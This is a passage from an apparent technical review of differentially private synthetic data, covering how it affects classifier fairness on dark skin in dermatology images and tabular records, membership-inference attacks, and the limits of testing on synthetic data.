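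Three of the generators often increased these differences. On one income table, they were nearly twice as large as with real data. The fourth, MST, kept the groups in almost exactly their original proportions and changed fairness and accuracy very little. Results varied more between datasets made at the same ε than between different values of ε. This is compatible with Ganev and colleagues' finding that stronger privacy does more harm, because they tested a far wider range of ε, from 0.01 to 100.

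Bullwinkel and colleagues also removed real records before training the generator, until every combination of group and outcome had as many records as the rarest one. Classifiers became fairer with almost no loss of accuracy. But these were large tables, whereas the light- and dark-skin groups in DDI have 415 images between them, and the rarest combination, cancers on dark skin, has 48. Balancing them would leave 192 images, which would make the privacy noise relatively larger. The privacy calculation also has to include the balancing step, because removing one patient from the rarest combination changes how many records the hospital keeps from the other three.

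### Too simple a model or too few records

Noise is only one reason private synthetic data can represent a group badly. Andrey and colleagues, who define disparate impact by comparing each group's results with synthetic data to its results with real data, distinguish two kinds of error. Approximation error arises when a generator is too simple to describe a group, however many records the group has. Estimation error arises when a group has too few records to show its patterns reliably, and privacy noise adds to this error.

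All their generators produce tables by choosing which columns depend directly on which others and then estimating those relationships. MST allows a column to depend directly on only one other, so even with data from a million patients it could not fully describe a rash whose colour depends on the combination of disease and skin tone. AIM, PrivBayes and GreedyBayes allow more complex relationships.

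To separate the two errors, Andrey and colleagues invented datasets with 40,000 records and six yes-or-no columns, one of which gave the person's group. They made ten versions of each of four settings:

- Base: the groups were equally large, with relationships simple enough for every generator except MST.
- Fewer samples: one group made up only 10% of the records.
- Higher complexity: the groups were equally large, but one had a column that depended on three others.
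- Double disadvantage: the more complex group also made up only 10%.

For each group, they measured the total variation distance between the real and synthetic data. This is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible records, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

When one group had fewer samples, every generator with little or no privacy noise represented that group less accurately. When the groups were the same size but one was more complex, MST and the simplest version of GreedyBayes usually did worse on the more complex group. When a group was both small and complex, the errors added up. AIM without noise could describe both groups, but it also did worse in this case than when the group was only small. Andrey and colleagues think AIM chose relationships that suited the majority and left out some needed to describe the minority.

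Adding privacy noise to AIM and PrivBayes favoured the majority when the groups differed in size. At ε = 1, AIM, but not PrivBayes, also favoured the simpler of two equally large groups, perhaps because the noise disrupted AIM's choice of which relationships between variables to model. The noise hardly affected MST's results, since most of its error came from the model being too simple.

One possible remedy is to train a separate generator for each group, so that the majority's data cannot determine which relationships the minority's generator learns. Andrey and colleagues use 1% of the privacy budget for noisy counts of the groups and the other 99% for training the generators. Each generator can use the full 99% because each person belongs to only one group. However, a small group's generator has to learn from that group's data alone, even for patterns that the group shares with the majority.

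The test used nearly 490,000 American census records, with about ten times as many white people as Black people. The table shows how much an income classifier's AUROC fell, in hundredths, when it was trained on synthetic instead of real data, so 1.20 means a fall of 0.012.

| Generator and ε | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, ε = 1, one generator | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
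| AIM, ε = 1, separate generators | 1.36 | 1.56 | 2.55 | 2.71 |
| AIM, ε = 10, one generator | 0.77 | 1.05 | 1.37 | 1.27 |
| AIM, ε = 10, separate generators | 0.62 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1, one generator | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.50 | 2.31 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1, separate generators | 2.21 | 2.46 | 3.84 | 3.28 |
| MST, ε = 1, one generator | 7.93 | 10.35 | 8.03 | 9.95 |
| MST, ε = 1, separate generators | 7.33 | 12.79 | 16.67 | 11.92 |

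At ε = 10, separate AIM generators helped all four groups, and Black women gained the most. At ε = 1, separate generators worsened results for Black men and Black women with all three methods. The benefit of a better-fitting model was apparently smaller than the harm from learning from fewer records under heavy noise.

Separate generators usually made the synthetic data more like the real data. With AIM at ε = 10, they roughly halved the average distance between the two for Black people when Andrey and colleagues compared columns two at a time. At ε = 1, that distance shrank only slightly, and it grew in comparisons of three or four columns at a time. A hospital that checks only simple statistics could therefore conclude that separate generators had helped a group when they had made the classifier worse for it.

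With a single generator, relaxing the privacy guarantee did little to improve how well MST represented Black people. Its average distance for Black men was 16.3 (in hundredths) at ε = 1 and 16.0 without any noise, about twice the figure for white men both times. This looks inconsistent with Bullwinkel and colleagues' good results for MST, but a generator that is fair for one classifier and one pair of groups may be unfair for others. Their study used logistic regression, a simple classifier that may not need the complex relationships MST leaves out, and on income data it compared only men and women.

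The method would also need changes for a small collection of skin images. At ε = 1, using 1% of the privacy budget on a group's count adds noise with a standard deviation of about 141. That hardly matters for the roughly 18,000 Black men or women in the census training data, but it is nearly three times a count of 50 patients.

### Private faces

The most direct evidence on images comes from Archbold, Hassan and Cheung's *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026). They first trained a latent diffusion model on 100,000 computer-rendered faces, which raised no privacy concern, then fine-tuned it on CelebA or FairFace, either without a privacy guarantee or with one at ε = 10 or ε = 1. DP-SGD changed only the layers that connect the labels to the image. The generated sets had the same mix of labels as the real ones, so groups did not shrink or grow as they had with PrivBayes and PATE-GAN.

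A classifier trained only on the generated faces then had to identify labels such as "smiling" or an age range on real photographs. Its average AUROC was:

| Dataset | No privacy guarantee | ε = 10 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.891 | 0.789 | 0.548 |
| FairFace | 0.872 | 0.595 | 0.514 |

For each label, Archbold and colleagues calculated the percentage of AUROC lost to privacy and compared it with how common the label was. On FairFace, rarer groups lost more at ε = 10, with a correlation of −0.73, but at ε = 1 the correlation was 0.02. On CelebA, the correlations were −0.08 at ε = 10 and −0.11 at ε = 1, both too weak to distinguish from chance.

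The lack of a pattern at ε = 1 is not good evidence that rarity stopped mattering, because the FairFace classifier's AUROC was close to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. If privacy reduces every label's AUROC to 0.5, a label that started at 0.95 loses 47% and one that started at 0.75 loses 33%. The percentage loss then depends only on the label's starting AUROC, so any effect of rarity would not be visible in the figures.

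This explanation does not work for CelebA at ε = 10, where the classifier was still well above chance. Smiling, for instance, is common in CelebA, but its AUROC fell substantially. Archbold and colleagues suggest that it matters how much of the picture a trait occupies. A smile, a necktie or a pair of glasses takes up a small part, so a little damage there can remove most of the evidence, while a trait that shows across the whole face gives the classifier other clues. They also mention that some labels are harder to classify, vary more from face to face or depend on other labels. They did not test these explanations separately. If area does matter, small diagnostic details in a skin photograph could be vulnerable even when the disease and skin tone are common.

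The strong FairFace correlation also has limits. It covers only 18 labels for race, sex and age. The two sexes are the most common labels, and noise may reduce accuracy less for sex than for the nine age ranges. The classifier also lost over 20% of its AUROC on both people in their twenties and Latino people, though each group made up more than 15% of FairFace.

### Giving scarce groups more weight

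Developers usually compensate for having few images of a small group by giving those images more weight, but this conflicts with clipping, as Kim, Roh and colleagues (2024) explain in *PFGuard*. If a developer clips a gradient to length 1 and then multiplies it by 10, one person can change the total by 10, but the noise is only enough to hide a change of 1, so the privacy guarantee is false. If the developer multiplies first and then clips, clipping cancels most of the extra weight. Raising the clipping limit preserves the weight but requires more noise for everyone.

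PFGuard avoids the conflict by balancing the groups in one place and adding the noise in another. Like PATE-GAN, it uses teacher models:

1. Divide the private images among the teachers, so that each image goes to only one of them.
2. Train each teacher on balanced batches. If 10% of the images show dark skin, each of those is nine times as likely to enter a batch as a light-skin image.
3. Combine the teachers' judgements of the generated images and add noise.
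4. Train the generator on the noisy result and release only the generator.

Even if a teacher model trains on a scarce image many times and memorises it, the image affects only that teacher. The noise still has to mask only one teacher's influence, so the balancing doesn't change the original privacy calculation.

Kim and colleagues made some rotated digits scarce in MNIST and added PFGuard to three existing private generators at ε = 10. With GS-WGAN, one of the three, the largest difference in accuracy between the rotated and unrotated versions of a digit fell from 17 points to 6, and overall accuracy stayed at 92.7%. The generated images as a whole resembled real ones slightly less.

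The CelebA test at ε = 1 had two classes, one of them scarce. With a generator called G-PATE and images 64 pixels wide, PFGuard raised accuracy on the scarce class from 2.3% to 37.8% but lowered it on the common class from 99.1% to 65.5%, mostly because the classifier chose the scarce class more often. The average of the two rose only from 50.7% to 51.7%, which is hardly better than guessing. With another generator, DataLens, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 27.6% on the scarce class and from 91.2% to 91.7% on the common one, but the classifier still got most of the scarce class wrong.

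Training more teachers also takes more computation, and Kim and colleagues recommend having no more teachers than the smallest group has images, so that each teacher can expect to receive at least one. With 1,000 teachers on MNIST, accuracy on a scarce digit dropped noticeably once it had fewer images than there were teachers. DDI has 207 images of dark skin, so the rule would allow up to 207 teachers with about three images each. If every teacher also needed a cancer on dark skin, there could be only 48, with about 14 images each. With fewer teachers, each would have more images to learn from but also more influence on the combined judgement. Hiding that influence would take more noise, which would obscure more of what the generator could learn.

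## Replacing private skin photographs with synthetic ones

To avoid the noise that differential privacy adds, a hospital can train an ordinary generator, publish synthetic images in place of its photographs, and test whether an attacker can work out whose photographs the generator was trained on. Or it can train a classifier on the real photographs with DP-SGD, which clips each image's gradient and adds noise, and publish only the classifier. Chung and colleagues compared these approaches on photographs of skin cancer and reported accuracy on light and dark skin separately.

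### Nine ways to make the images

The classifier had to tell apart three cancers in photographs from Fitzpatrick17k: 375 of basal cell carcinoma, 357 of squamous cell carcinoma and 192 of melanoma. A classifier that always answered "basal cell carcinoma" would be right 41% of the time. The team split the data into two folds and averaged the results.

They tried nine methods of making synthetic images. Seven have no formal privacy guarantee:

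- a variational autoencoder (VAE), trained from scratch
- DDPM, a diffusion model also trained from scratch, which partly covers an image with noise and then removes it
- a GAN that could already generate faces, fine-tuned on the skin photographs
- Stable Diffusion adapted with LoRA
- Stable Diffusion adapted with textual inversion
- DCDM, which adjusts the pixels of a small set of images until a neural network represents them, on average, much as it represents the photographs
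- SMP-LoRA, which adds a simulated membership attack to LoRA training and penalises the generator when the attack succeeds

The other two methods use differential privacy. DP-LDMs fine-tunes only Stable Diffusion's attention layers, which relate parts of the image to one another and to the prompt. DP-Sinkhorn starts with a generator trained on other Fitzpatrick17k photographs, then trains it further, with added noise, to match the private photographs.

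The team made three synthetic images for every real training photograph, except with DCDM, which is designed to compress a dataset. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on the synthetic images alone. The table shows its accuracy overall and on two skin types, with the change from the non-private classifier in brackets. For the two private generators, ε is inferred by matching their overall accuracy to the study's fuller results.

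| Training data and method | ε | Overall | Type II | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy | – | 73.4% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Real, DP-SGD | 10 | 55.2% | 54.3% (−16.9) | 57.0% (−18.7) |
| Real, DP-SGD | 100 | 67.1% | 64.9% (−6.3) | 64.8% (−10.9) |
| Real, DP-SGD | 5,000 | 69.5% | 67.9% (−3.3) | 66.6% (−9.1) |
| Real, DP-SGD | 7,000 | 71.7% | 70.2% (−1.0) | 78.3% (+2.6) |
| Synthetic, GAN | – | 67.5% | 66.1% (−5.1) | 79.8% (+4.1) |
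| Synthetic, VAE | – | 70.6% | 66.1% (−5.1) | 82.0% (+6.3) |
| Synthetic, DDPM | – | 68.1% | 64.8% (−6.4) | 69.8% (−5.9) |
| Synthetic, LoRA | – | 74.0% | 72.2% (+1.0) | 75.3% (−0.4) |
| Synthetic, textual inversion | – | 71.5% | 68.5% (−2.7) | 77.4% (+1.7) |
| Synthetic, DCDM | – | 71.2% | 67.3% (−3.9) | 71.9% (−3.8) |
| Synthetic, SMP-LoRA | – | 74.2% | 72.6% (+1.4) | 82.0% (+6.3) |
| Synthetic, DP-LDMs | 250 | 71.6% | 69.2% (−2.0) | 71.1% (−4.6) |
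| Synthetic, DP-Sinkhorn | 500 | 56.7% | 52.3% (−18.9) | 53.3% (−22.4) |

Chung and colleagues averaged the rows and found that DP-SGD lost 6.9 points of accuracy on type II skin and 9.0 on type VI, while the synthetic methods lost 4.9 and 2.1. (The nine synthetic rows actually average a loss of 4.6 points on type II.) They concluded that synthetic data preserves accuracy on dark skin better than DP-SGD does.

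### Methods with a guarantee and methods without one

Every DP-SGD row in that comparison comes from a method with a privacy guarantee, however weak, but seven of the nine synthetic rows do not. Splitting the synthetic rows changes the picture:

| Methods | Change on type II | Change on type VI |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD on real photographs (four settings) | −6.9 | −9.0 |
| Generators without a guarantee (seven) | −3.0 | +1.2 |
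| Generators with a guarantee (two) | −10.5 | −13.5 |

The private generators did worse than DP-SGD on both skin types. Adding noise to either the generator or the classifier lowered accuracy two to three points more on type VI than on type II. Much of the advantage that Chung and colleagues attribute to synthetic data therefore comes from comparing methods without a privacy guarantee to methods that have one.

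The regrouping has its own weakness, since it leaves only two private generators and DP-Sinkhorn accounts for most of their loss. DP-LDMs lost only 2.0 and 4.6 points. The DP-SGD average depends just as heavily on its ε = 10 result, without which the losses shrink to 3.5 points on type II and 5.8 on type VI. The team also chose one of five settings for each synthetic method, looking for high accuracy at an acceptable risk, whereas the DP-SGD average includes deliberately strict settings.

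Two of the DP-SGD rows can hardly be called private training. At ε = 5,000, one patient's photograph may change the probability of a result by a factor with more than 2,000 digits. These rows can still be informative, because a little noise may defeat practical attacks even when the formal guarantee is too weak to matter. But they are little help in estimating how much accuracy is lost under a meaningful guarantee.

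It is fairer to compare the methods at the same ε. Chung and colleagues do this for overall accuracy, but not for accuracy by skin type. At ε = 10, classifiers trained on synthetic images were right 71.1% of the time when the images came from DP-LDMs and 52.8% when they came from DP-Sinkhorn, compared with 55.2% for classifiers trained on real photographs with DP-SGD. At ε = 100, the figures were 70.5%, 56.6% and 67.1%, respectively.

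The DP-LDMs result would be very good news if it held up, but oddly, accuracy barely changed as ε rose from 10 to 500 (71.1% to 72.0%). This suggests that the images depended little on the private fine-tuning. Stable Diffusion's public training may have supplied the useful information, although another study found that the model's images of skin disease were nearly useless for training without adaptation. Or the program may have started from the private photographs when it generated the images. Chung and colleagues display the synthetic images as variants of particular real ones, and the paper does not make clear how this worked for DP-LDMs. If generation did reuse the photographs, the privacy guarantee for the fine-tuned model would not cover the images.

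### How many dark-skin photographs stand behind the result

Chung and colleagues do not give the number of type VI photographs in their test, but other counts of Fitzpatrick17k set a limit. Mexia Diaz and colleagues found 60 malignant lesions on type VI skin in the whole dataset, out of 2,158 malignant images. Chung and colleagues used only 924 malignant images, so their number could be closer to 30. They have published their exact data splits, so readers could count the photographs themselves.

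An accuracy of 75.7% has a standard error of about 5.5 points when measured on 60 images and about 7.8 points on 30. The average loss of 2.1 points on type VI is about one photograph out of 60, and SMP-LoRA's gain of 6.3 points is about four. All the classifiers were tested on the same patients, so differences between them are somewhat more reliable than these standard errors suggest.

The table shows signs of this instability. DP-SGD at ε = 5,000 and at ε = 7,000 gave almost the same overall accuracy, but accuracy on type VI rose from 66.6% to 78.3%. Training on images from the VAE, which was trained from scratch on a few hundred photographs, supposedly gave accuracy 6.3 points higher on type VI than training on those photographs, but 5.1 points lower on type II. The VAE might help a little by smoothing out accidental features of a small training set, but nothing in the method explains why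 it would help only on very dark skin.

The mix of cancers also differs between the groups. Sagers and colleagues counted 7 basal cell and 23 squamous cell carcinomas on type VI skin in the dataset, compared with 156 and 180 on type II. A classifier that tends to predict squamous cell carcinoma will therefore appear more accurate on type VI. This may partly explain why even the non-private classifier was more accurate on type VI than on type II.

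Combining types V and VI would have helped, since Fitzpatrick17k has 146 malignant lesions of type V. Chung and colleagues also ran their experiments on 2,000 CelebA faces and 2,000 chest X-rays, but they did not break down accuracy by group for either, so their fairness result comes only from the smallest of the three datasets.

### Synthetic images built from real lesions

Carrión and Norouzi took a different approach with cgDDI, a system that turns the 656 photographs in DDI into 266,136 synthetic images. It works in three steps:

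1. **Healthy skin.** An inpainting model removes the lesion from a real photograph and fills the hole with healthy skin. The program needs an outline of each lesion, which was available for 334 photographs. After discarding images with visible faults, the researchers kept 309.
2. **Lesion mapping.** The program cuts out each of the 334 lesions and pastes it onto the healthy images, keeping it away from the edges of the skin. This produced 80,427 images. It works even for a disease with a single photograph, because no model has to learn what the disease looks like.
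3. **Disease generation.** Textual inversion and LoRA teach Stable Diffusion each disease. An extra penalty, calculated on the healthy images from step 1, discourages the model from forgetting what ordinary skin looks like. The program then combines each healthy image with each of 40 diseases and three skin tones, five times over, which gives 185,400 images.

The third step gives every disease the same number of images on every skin tone. Carrión and Norouzi say that a disease needs about ten photographs for good results, but only 13 of the DDI categories have more than ten. The other 27 diseases must have had between two and ten, so the equal image counts conceal large differences in how many photographs each disease started with.

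They trained a classifier to separate malignant from benign lesions and tested it on real DDI photographs it had not seen, in five folds:

| Training data | Average | Light | Medium | Dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 82.4% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 89.7% |
| Healthy and lesion-mapped images | 81.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 82.9% |
| Disease-generated images | 84.7% | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| All synthetic images | 86.4% | 88.9% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
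| All synthetic images, then real photographs | 90.9% | 93.3% | 86.4% | 93.0% |

Replacing the photographs raised average accuracy by 4.0 points and accuracy on medium skin, the worst-served group, by 9.5. Accuracy on dark skin fell by 3.7 points, or about eight of the 207 images. The drop could be due to chance, but accuracy on dark skin was lower than with real data in all three synthetic-only rows, including the one in which real lesions are pasted onto new skin.

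Lower accuracy does not necessarily mean more missed cancers. EOM, which compares detection rates across skin tones, rose from 58.7% to 81.9% with synthetic images alone. The classifier may have caught more cancers on dark skin while raising more false alarms, or detection rates in the other groups may have moved closer to those on dark skin. Carrión and Norouzi do not report the detection rates needed to tell which happened.

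Further training on real photographs raised accuracy on dark skin to 93.0%, above the real-only classifier. The improvement over PatchAlign, the best existing method, was much smaller. PatchAlign, which trains only on real photographs and links parts of each image to the diagnosis, reached 92.3% on dark skin, and the 0.7-point difference is one or two images. The advantage of combining synthetic and real images was larger on light skin (3.7 points) and medium skin (6.1 points).

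Part of the benefit may also come from information leaked from the test photographs. Carrión and Norouzi excluded synthetic images made from a test photograph. However, the project's code page, *cgDDI* (2026), offers one fine-tuned generator for each disease, not one for each disease and fold, and its instructions do not mention retraining the generators. If a generator was fine-tuned on all the photographs of its disease, the remaining synthetic images could still contain information about the test lesions.

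### Accuracy on a second collection

Carrión and Norouzi repeated the experiment with the small expert-verified subset of Fitzpatrick17k. Synthetic images made from DDI raised accuracy on Fitzpatrick17k from 60.5% to 74.4%, although the two collections had only one disease in common.

The test set was tiny. The paper reports 55 test images, 16 of them showing dark skin, but every published score fits a set of 43, with 15 showing light skin, 17 medium and 11 dark. With 43 images, the 13.9-point gain amounts to six more correct answers, two on light skin, four on medium and none on dark. Accuracy on dark skin was 72.7% (8 of 11) whether the researchers trained on real DDI photographs or on synthetic images. It fell to 54.5% (6 of 11) when they trained on the synthetic images and then on real DDI photographs.

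The scores for the DDI test images fit a similar pattern, with 40 images of dark skin. The percentages can therefore be turned back into numbers of correct answers on dark skin:

| Training source | Test images | Real only | Synthetic only | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k | Fitzpatrick17k (11) | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | DDI (40) | 35 | 33 | 31 |
| DDI | Fitzpatrick17k (11) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
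| Both | Fitzpatrick17k (11) | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Both | DDI (40) | 36 | 32 | 37 |

With the five-fold DDI result included, classifiers trained only on synthetic images did worse on dark skin than those trained on real photographs in five of six comparisons, and equally well in the sixth. No single comparison is strong evidence, and the six are not independent because they reuse many of the same photographs.

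Adding real photographs improved performance when they came from the same collection as the test images, but reduced it on dark skin when they came only from the other collection. The same could happen at hospitals whose patients or cameras differ from those behind the synthetic data. The paper also describes combining lesions and skin across the two collections but does not clearly explain which of these images were used in which transfer test, so the second collection may not have been completely new to the system.

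### What replacement costs on dark skin

Chung and colleagues found almost no average loss on type VI skin from replacing photographs, and a slight gain if the private generators are left out. Carrión and Norouzi found a small loss nearly every time. The two studies seem to disagree, but they had so few patients that both results are compatible with a true change of a few points in either direction. The results make a very large loss unlikely for these tasks, at least with good generators that have no privacy noise.

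In one cgDDI test, adding real photographs to the synthetic training images raised accuracy from 85% to 92% on diseases with more than ten photographs, but did not improve it on diseases with fewer. This suggests that when a disease has many real photographs, they contain details that the synthetic images leave out. When it has only one or two, the synthetic images may already capture most of the useful information in them.

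Neither study shows that a hospital could replace its whole archive. Chung and colleagues included only three cancers, and DDI consists of lesions that doctors chose to biopsy. Eczema, psoriasis and other inflammatory conditions, whose appearance changes most on dark skin, are almost absent. The best generators in both studies also started from Stable Diffusion, so they relied on billions of public images as well as the photographs they were meant to replace.

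cgDDI is unsuitable for protecting patients' privacy, though Carrión and Norouzi do not present it as a way to do so. Its healthy images keep the real skin around the lesion, and its 80,427 lesion-mapped images contain real lesions, each appearing in about 240 images on average. DDI was already public, so cgDDI exposed no new patients, but a hospital that used the method on a private archive and released the results would be publishing parts of its patients' photographs. Carrión and Norouzi ran no privacy tests, so the evidence on privacy in this comparison comes from Chung and colleagues.

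### How well the attacks did

Chung and colleagues ran three attacks, using the strongest attacker in their scheme, who already has some of the training photographs:

1. For an attacker who has the synthetic images, a neural network turns each image into a list of numbers. The attack finds the synthetic images most similar to a given photograph and averages the similarity. High similarity suggests that the generator trained on that photograph.
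2. For an attacker who has the classifier, the attack measures its error on the photograph. A low error suggests that the photograph influenced the training.
3. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, looks at one photograph at a time. The attacker trains many copies of the model, some with the photograph and some without, and records how confident each copy is about it. The attack then calculates

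ratio = probability of the real model's score if the photograph was used / probability of that score if it was not

A high ratio suggests that the photograph was in the training set.

For the first two attacks, the main measure was the percentage of training photographs that the attacker identified while wrongly flagging 1% of the photographs not used in training. Guessing would identify 1%. On skin photographs, the image attack identified 8–10% of the photographs used to produce the LoRA images, depending on the setting, and the classifier attack identified 4–8%. On chest X-rays, the classifier attack identified more than the image attack, 41% against 15% at one setting. Chung and colleagues suggest that X-rays look so alike that a close match between images reveals little about which ones were used in training. So whether a hospital should publish the images or only a classifier depends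 on the kind of picture.

The classifier attack was not sensitive enough to rank the methods on skin photographs. It identified 5.6% of the training photographs both for a classifier with no privacy protection and for one trained with DP-SGD at ε = 10. LoRA's 4.4%, at the setting used in the skin-type table, is therefore poor evidence that synthetic data protected privacy. The attack's AUROC does differ between the two classifiers (0.739 without privacy protection and 0.537 at ε = 10). But for every synthetic method, the AUROCs printed for Fitzpatrick17k match those for CelebA to three decimals. This is almost certainly a copying error, so the synthetic methods' AUROCs are unreliable for at least one of the two datasets.

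A defence that works on one kind of image can also fail on another. SMP-LoRA, which trains against a simulated attacker, produced the most accurate X-ray classifier in the study, with an AUROC of 0.751 compared with 0.692 for training on real X-rays. At that setting, the image attack identified 94% of the X-rays used in training. On skin photographs, it identified only 9% of the training images for the version in the skin-type table.

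### Why a low attack score is weaker than a guarantee

An average can hide a complete loss of privacy for one person. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, make the point with a "name and shame" algorithm that ignores all its data except to announce whether one particular person is in it. That person has no privacy at all. Yet over a test set of |D| people,

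share of members identified ≤ share of non-members wrongly accused + 1/|D|

With 10,000 people, the attacker appears to do at most 0.01 percentage points better than guessing. Adding more people makes the score look even better but doesn't make the victim any safer.

This matters for dark skin because models tend to memorise unusual examples, and a photograph of type VI skin may be unusual in an archive of mostly light skin. Chung and colleagues reported low average attack success but did not break it down by skin type, so the risk could be higher for the patients whom the synthetic data is supposed to help.

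Aerni and colleagues recommend measuring the risk to the most vulnerable examples, which they imitate by mislabelling some training images. A model can reproduce a wrong label only by memorising the image. In tests on a standard set of small everyday pictures, with attacks adapted to each defence, five defences without formal privacy guarantees leaked about ten times as much as earlier evaluations had found. Well-tuned DP-SGD, with too little noise for a meaningful guarantee, protected the vulnerable images better than all five at similar accuracy.

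Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, applied the same test to classifiers trained on synthetic images. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on private pictures, used it to alter each of those pictures, and trained a classifier only on the altered versions. The classifier was 82.6% accurate, and the attack identified 12.65% of the vulnerable images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A classifier trained on the real pictures with DP-SGD was slightly more accurate, at 83.3%, and the attack identified 0.40% of the vulnerable images.

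Chung and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that synthetic images balance accuracy and privacy better than DP-SGD. In their LiRA attack, which also used mislabelled photographs, LoRA and textual inversion leaked less than the DP-SGD baseline. They suggest that making three images from each photograph reduces that photograph's influence. They ran this attack on only three generators, none of them private, because it requires so much computation.

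Dataset size probably explains some of the disagreement. Zhao and Zhang had about 50,000 training pictures, enough for DP-SGD to learn despite the noise, while Chung and colleagues had a few hundred. The generation method also matters. When Zhao and Zhang generated pictures from text alone instead of altering private ones, the attack did little better than guessing. This is encouraging, but mislabelled images may be the wrong test for Stable Diffusion, which is not very sensitive to wrong labels but could still reproduce a distinctive scar.

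Looking at the synthetic images does not settle whether private ones are exposed either. Zhao and Zhang tested one method that compresses a dataset into fewer images. It revealed only 1.5% of the vulnerable pictures, as measured by the attack, but its synthetic images were almost exact copies of private ones. Another method produced images that looked nothing like the private pictures, yet the final classifier revealed 43% of the vulnerable ones, because the synthetic images triggered what an earlier model had memorised and passed it on to the classifier.

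A differential privacy guarantee does not depend on any particular attack. Applied to membership inference, it means that for any attacker

chance of identifying a member ≤ e^ε × chance of a false accusation + δ

With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false-accusation rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify a member more than 0.27% of the time, even with methods not yet invented. With ε = 10, the formula gives a bound of about 2,200%, which sets no limit because no rate can exceed 100%. Evidence that such a generator protects people therefore has to come from testing it with attacks, as it does for ordinary generators.

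*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, explains that attacks can set only a lower limit on ε. The true-positive rate of Zhao and Zhang's attack on the altered pictures was about 126 times its false-positive rate. If we ignore δ and sampling error, ε was therefore at least ln 126, or about 4.8. A failed attack gives a lower limit near zero, which is compatible with any true ε, even an infinite one.

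New attacks can also make old results obsolete. *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic* (Mustaquim, 2025) describes one that needs neither the generator nor any real records. It clusters the synthetic records and uses the cluster centres to infer where the real ones are likely to lie. Tests on health, financial and other sensitive data showed measurable leakage, even from some generators trained with differential privacy. This is consistent with their guarantees, which limit leakage without eliminating it. But a hospital that had tested its synthetic images only against earlier attacks would have no such guaranteed limit, and it could not recall images that others had already downloaded.

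## Testing and retraining when only synthetic data is available

Someone who downloads a hospital's synthetic images usually has no real photographs to test a classifier on. Training on some of the synthetic images and testing on the rest may not reveal the generator's errors, because both sets contain them. For example, if the generator makes eczema on dark skin too red, a classifier that has learned to rely on redness will score well on the synthetic test images. It could still miss much of the eczema on real patients with dark skin, and the person who built it would have no way of knowing.

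### Models that look fairer on synthetic tests

Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models*, measured this problem on two tables of personal records. The Adult table comes from a US census and is used to predict who has a high income. The COMPAS table covers criminal defendants in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend. The team made differentially private synthetic copies of both tables with PrivBayes and two GAN-based generators, trained classifiers on the copies, and tested the classifiers on synthetic and on real records.

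In nearly every case, the classifiers treated the groups less equally on real records than on synthetic ones. The only exceptions came from the Adult table at ε = 0.1. The team reported the direction of these differences but not their size. With PrivBayes, AUROC was 0.02 to 0.19 higher on the real records, so a recipient testing on synthetic data would have underestimated the classifier's overall performance and overestimated its fairness.

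A follow-up paper, *Assessment of Differentially Private Synthetic Data for Utility and Fairness* (Pereira, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023), compared seven generators. The table shows results at ε = 5 for the three generators that work from noisy counts. Each figure is the difference in percentage points between two groups (men and women in Adult, two racial groups in COMPAS).

| Records and generator | Positive predictions, real test | Positive predictions, synthetic test | True-positive rate, real test | True-positive rate, synthetic test |
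|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, MWEM PGM | 16.8 | 15.9 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| Adult, MST | 8.3 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Adult, PrivBayes | 5.1 | 3.5 | 9.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS, MWEM PGM | 21.8 | 19.0 | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| COMPAS, MST | 18.2 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| COMPAS, PrivBayes | 21.1 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 15.8 |

The synthetic test showed a smaller gap than the real-data test in 10 of the 12 comparisons. With MWEM PGM, the two tests never differed by more than 3 points, and the team concluded that data from this method can give a realistic picture of fairness. With MST on COMPAS, the gap was more than 40% smaller in the synthetic test on both measures. A recipient who has only the synthetic records cannot tell whether the gap they measure is close to the real one or much too small.

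The GAN-based generators did much worse. An income classifier trained on data from one of them, PATE-CTGAN, put almost everyone in the low-income category. It was 94% accurate for both sexes on synthetic records, but on real records it was 89% accurate for women and 70% for men. In the real table, 11% of women and 30% of men had high incomes, but the generator gave both sexes a rate of about 6%, so testing on synthetic records did not reveal the accuracy gap.

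Testing on synthetic data can be misleading even when the classifier was trained on real data. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Yuan and Wang (2025) propose that an outside auditor receive real records, make a private synthetic copy and delete the originals. They tested this with an MST-type generator at ε = 1, averaging the results of 100 copies. For one income classifier, the rates of positive predictions for men and women differed by 19.3 points on the real records but only 1.1 on the synthetic ones. An auditor who used the copies and allowed a gap of up to 10 points would have wrongly passed this classifier. Yuan and Wang still call the copies a good approximation, because the error averaged less than 10 points across all their fairness measures. They add that the copies are more accurate if the auditor tells the generator in advance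 to preserve the link between the protected trait and the outcome.

### Why synthetic test data can still help

van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, argue that a small real test set can be less accurate than a large synthetic one. Real test images give the right answer on average, but with few of them the answer varies a lot by chance. A generator can produce any number of test records, which removes most of the chance error but adds a systematic error of its own, b. For a classifier with true accuracy p on a group with n real test images, the synthetic estimate is better, roughly, when

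b² < p(1 − p) / n

If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% and using synthetic images shifts the measured accuracy by 5 points, a synthetic test estimates accuracy better than a real one for groups with fewer than 64 real images. If the shift is 10 points, the limit is 16 images. However, the size of the shift is unknown unless someone has enough real data to measure it.

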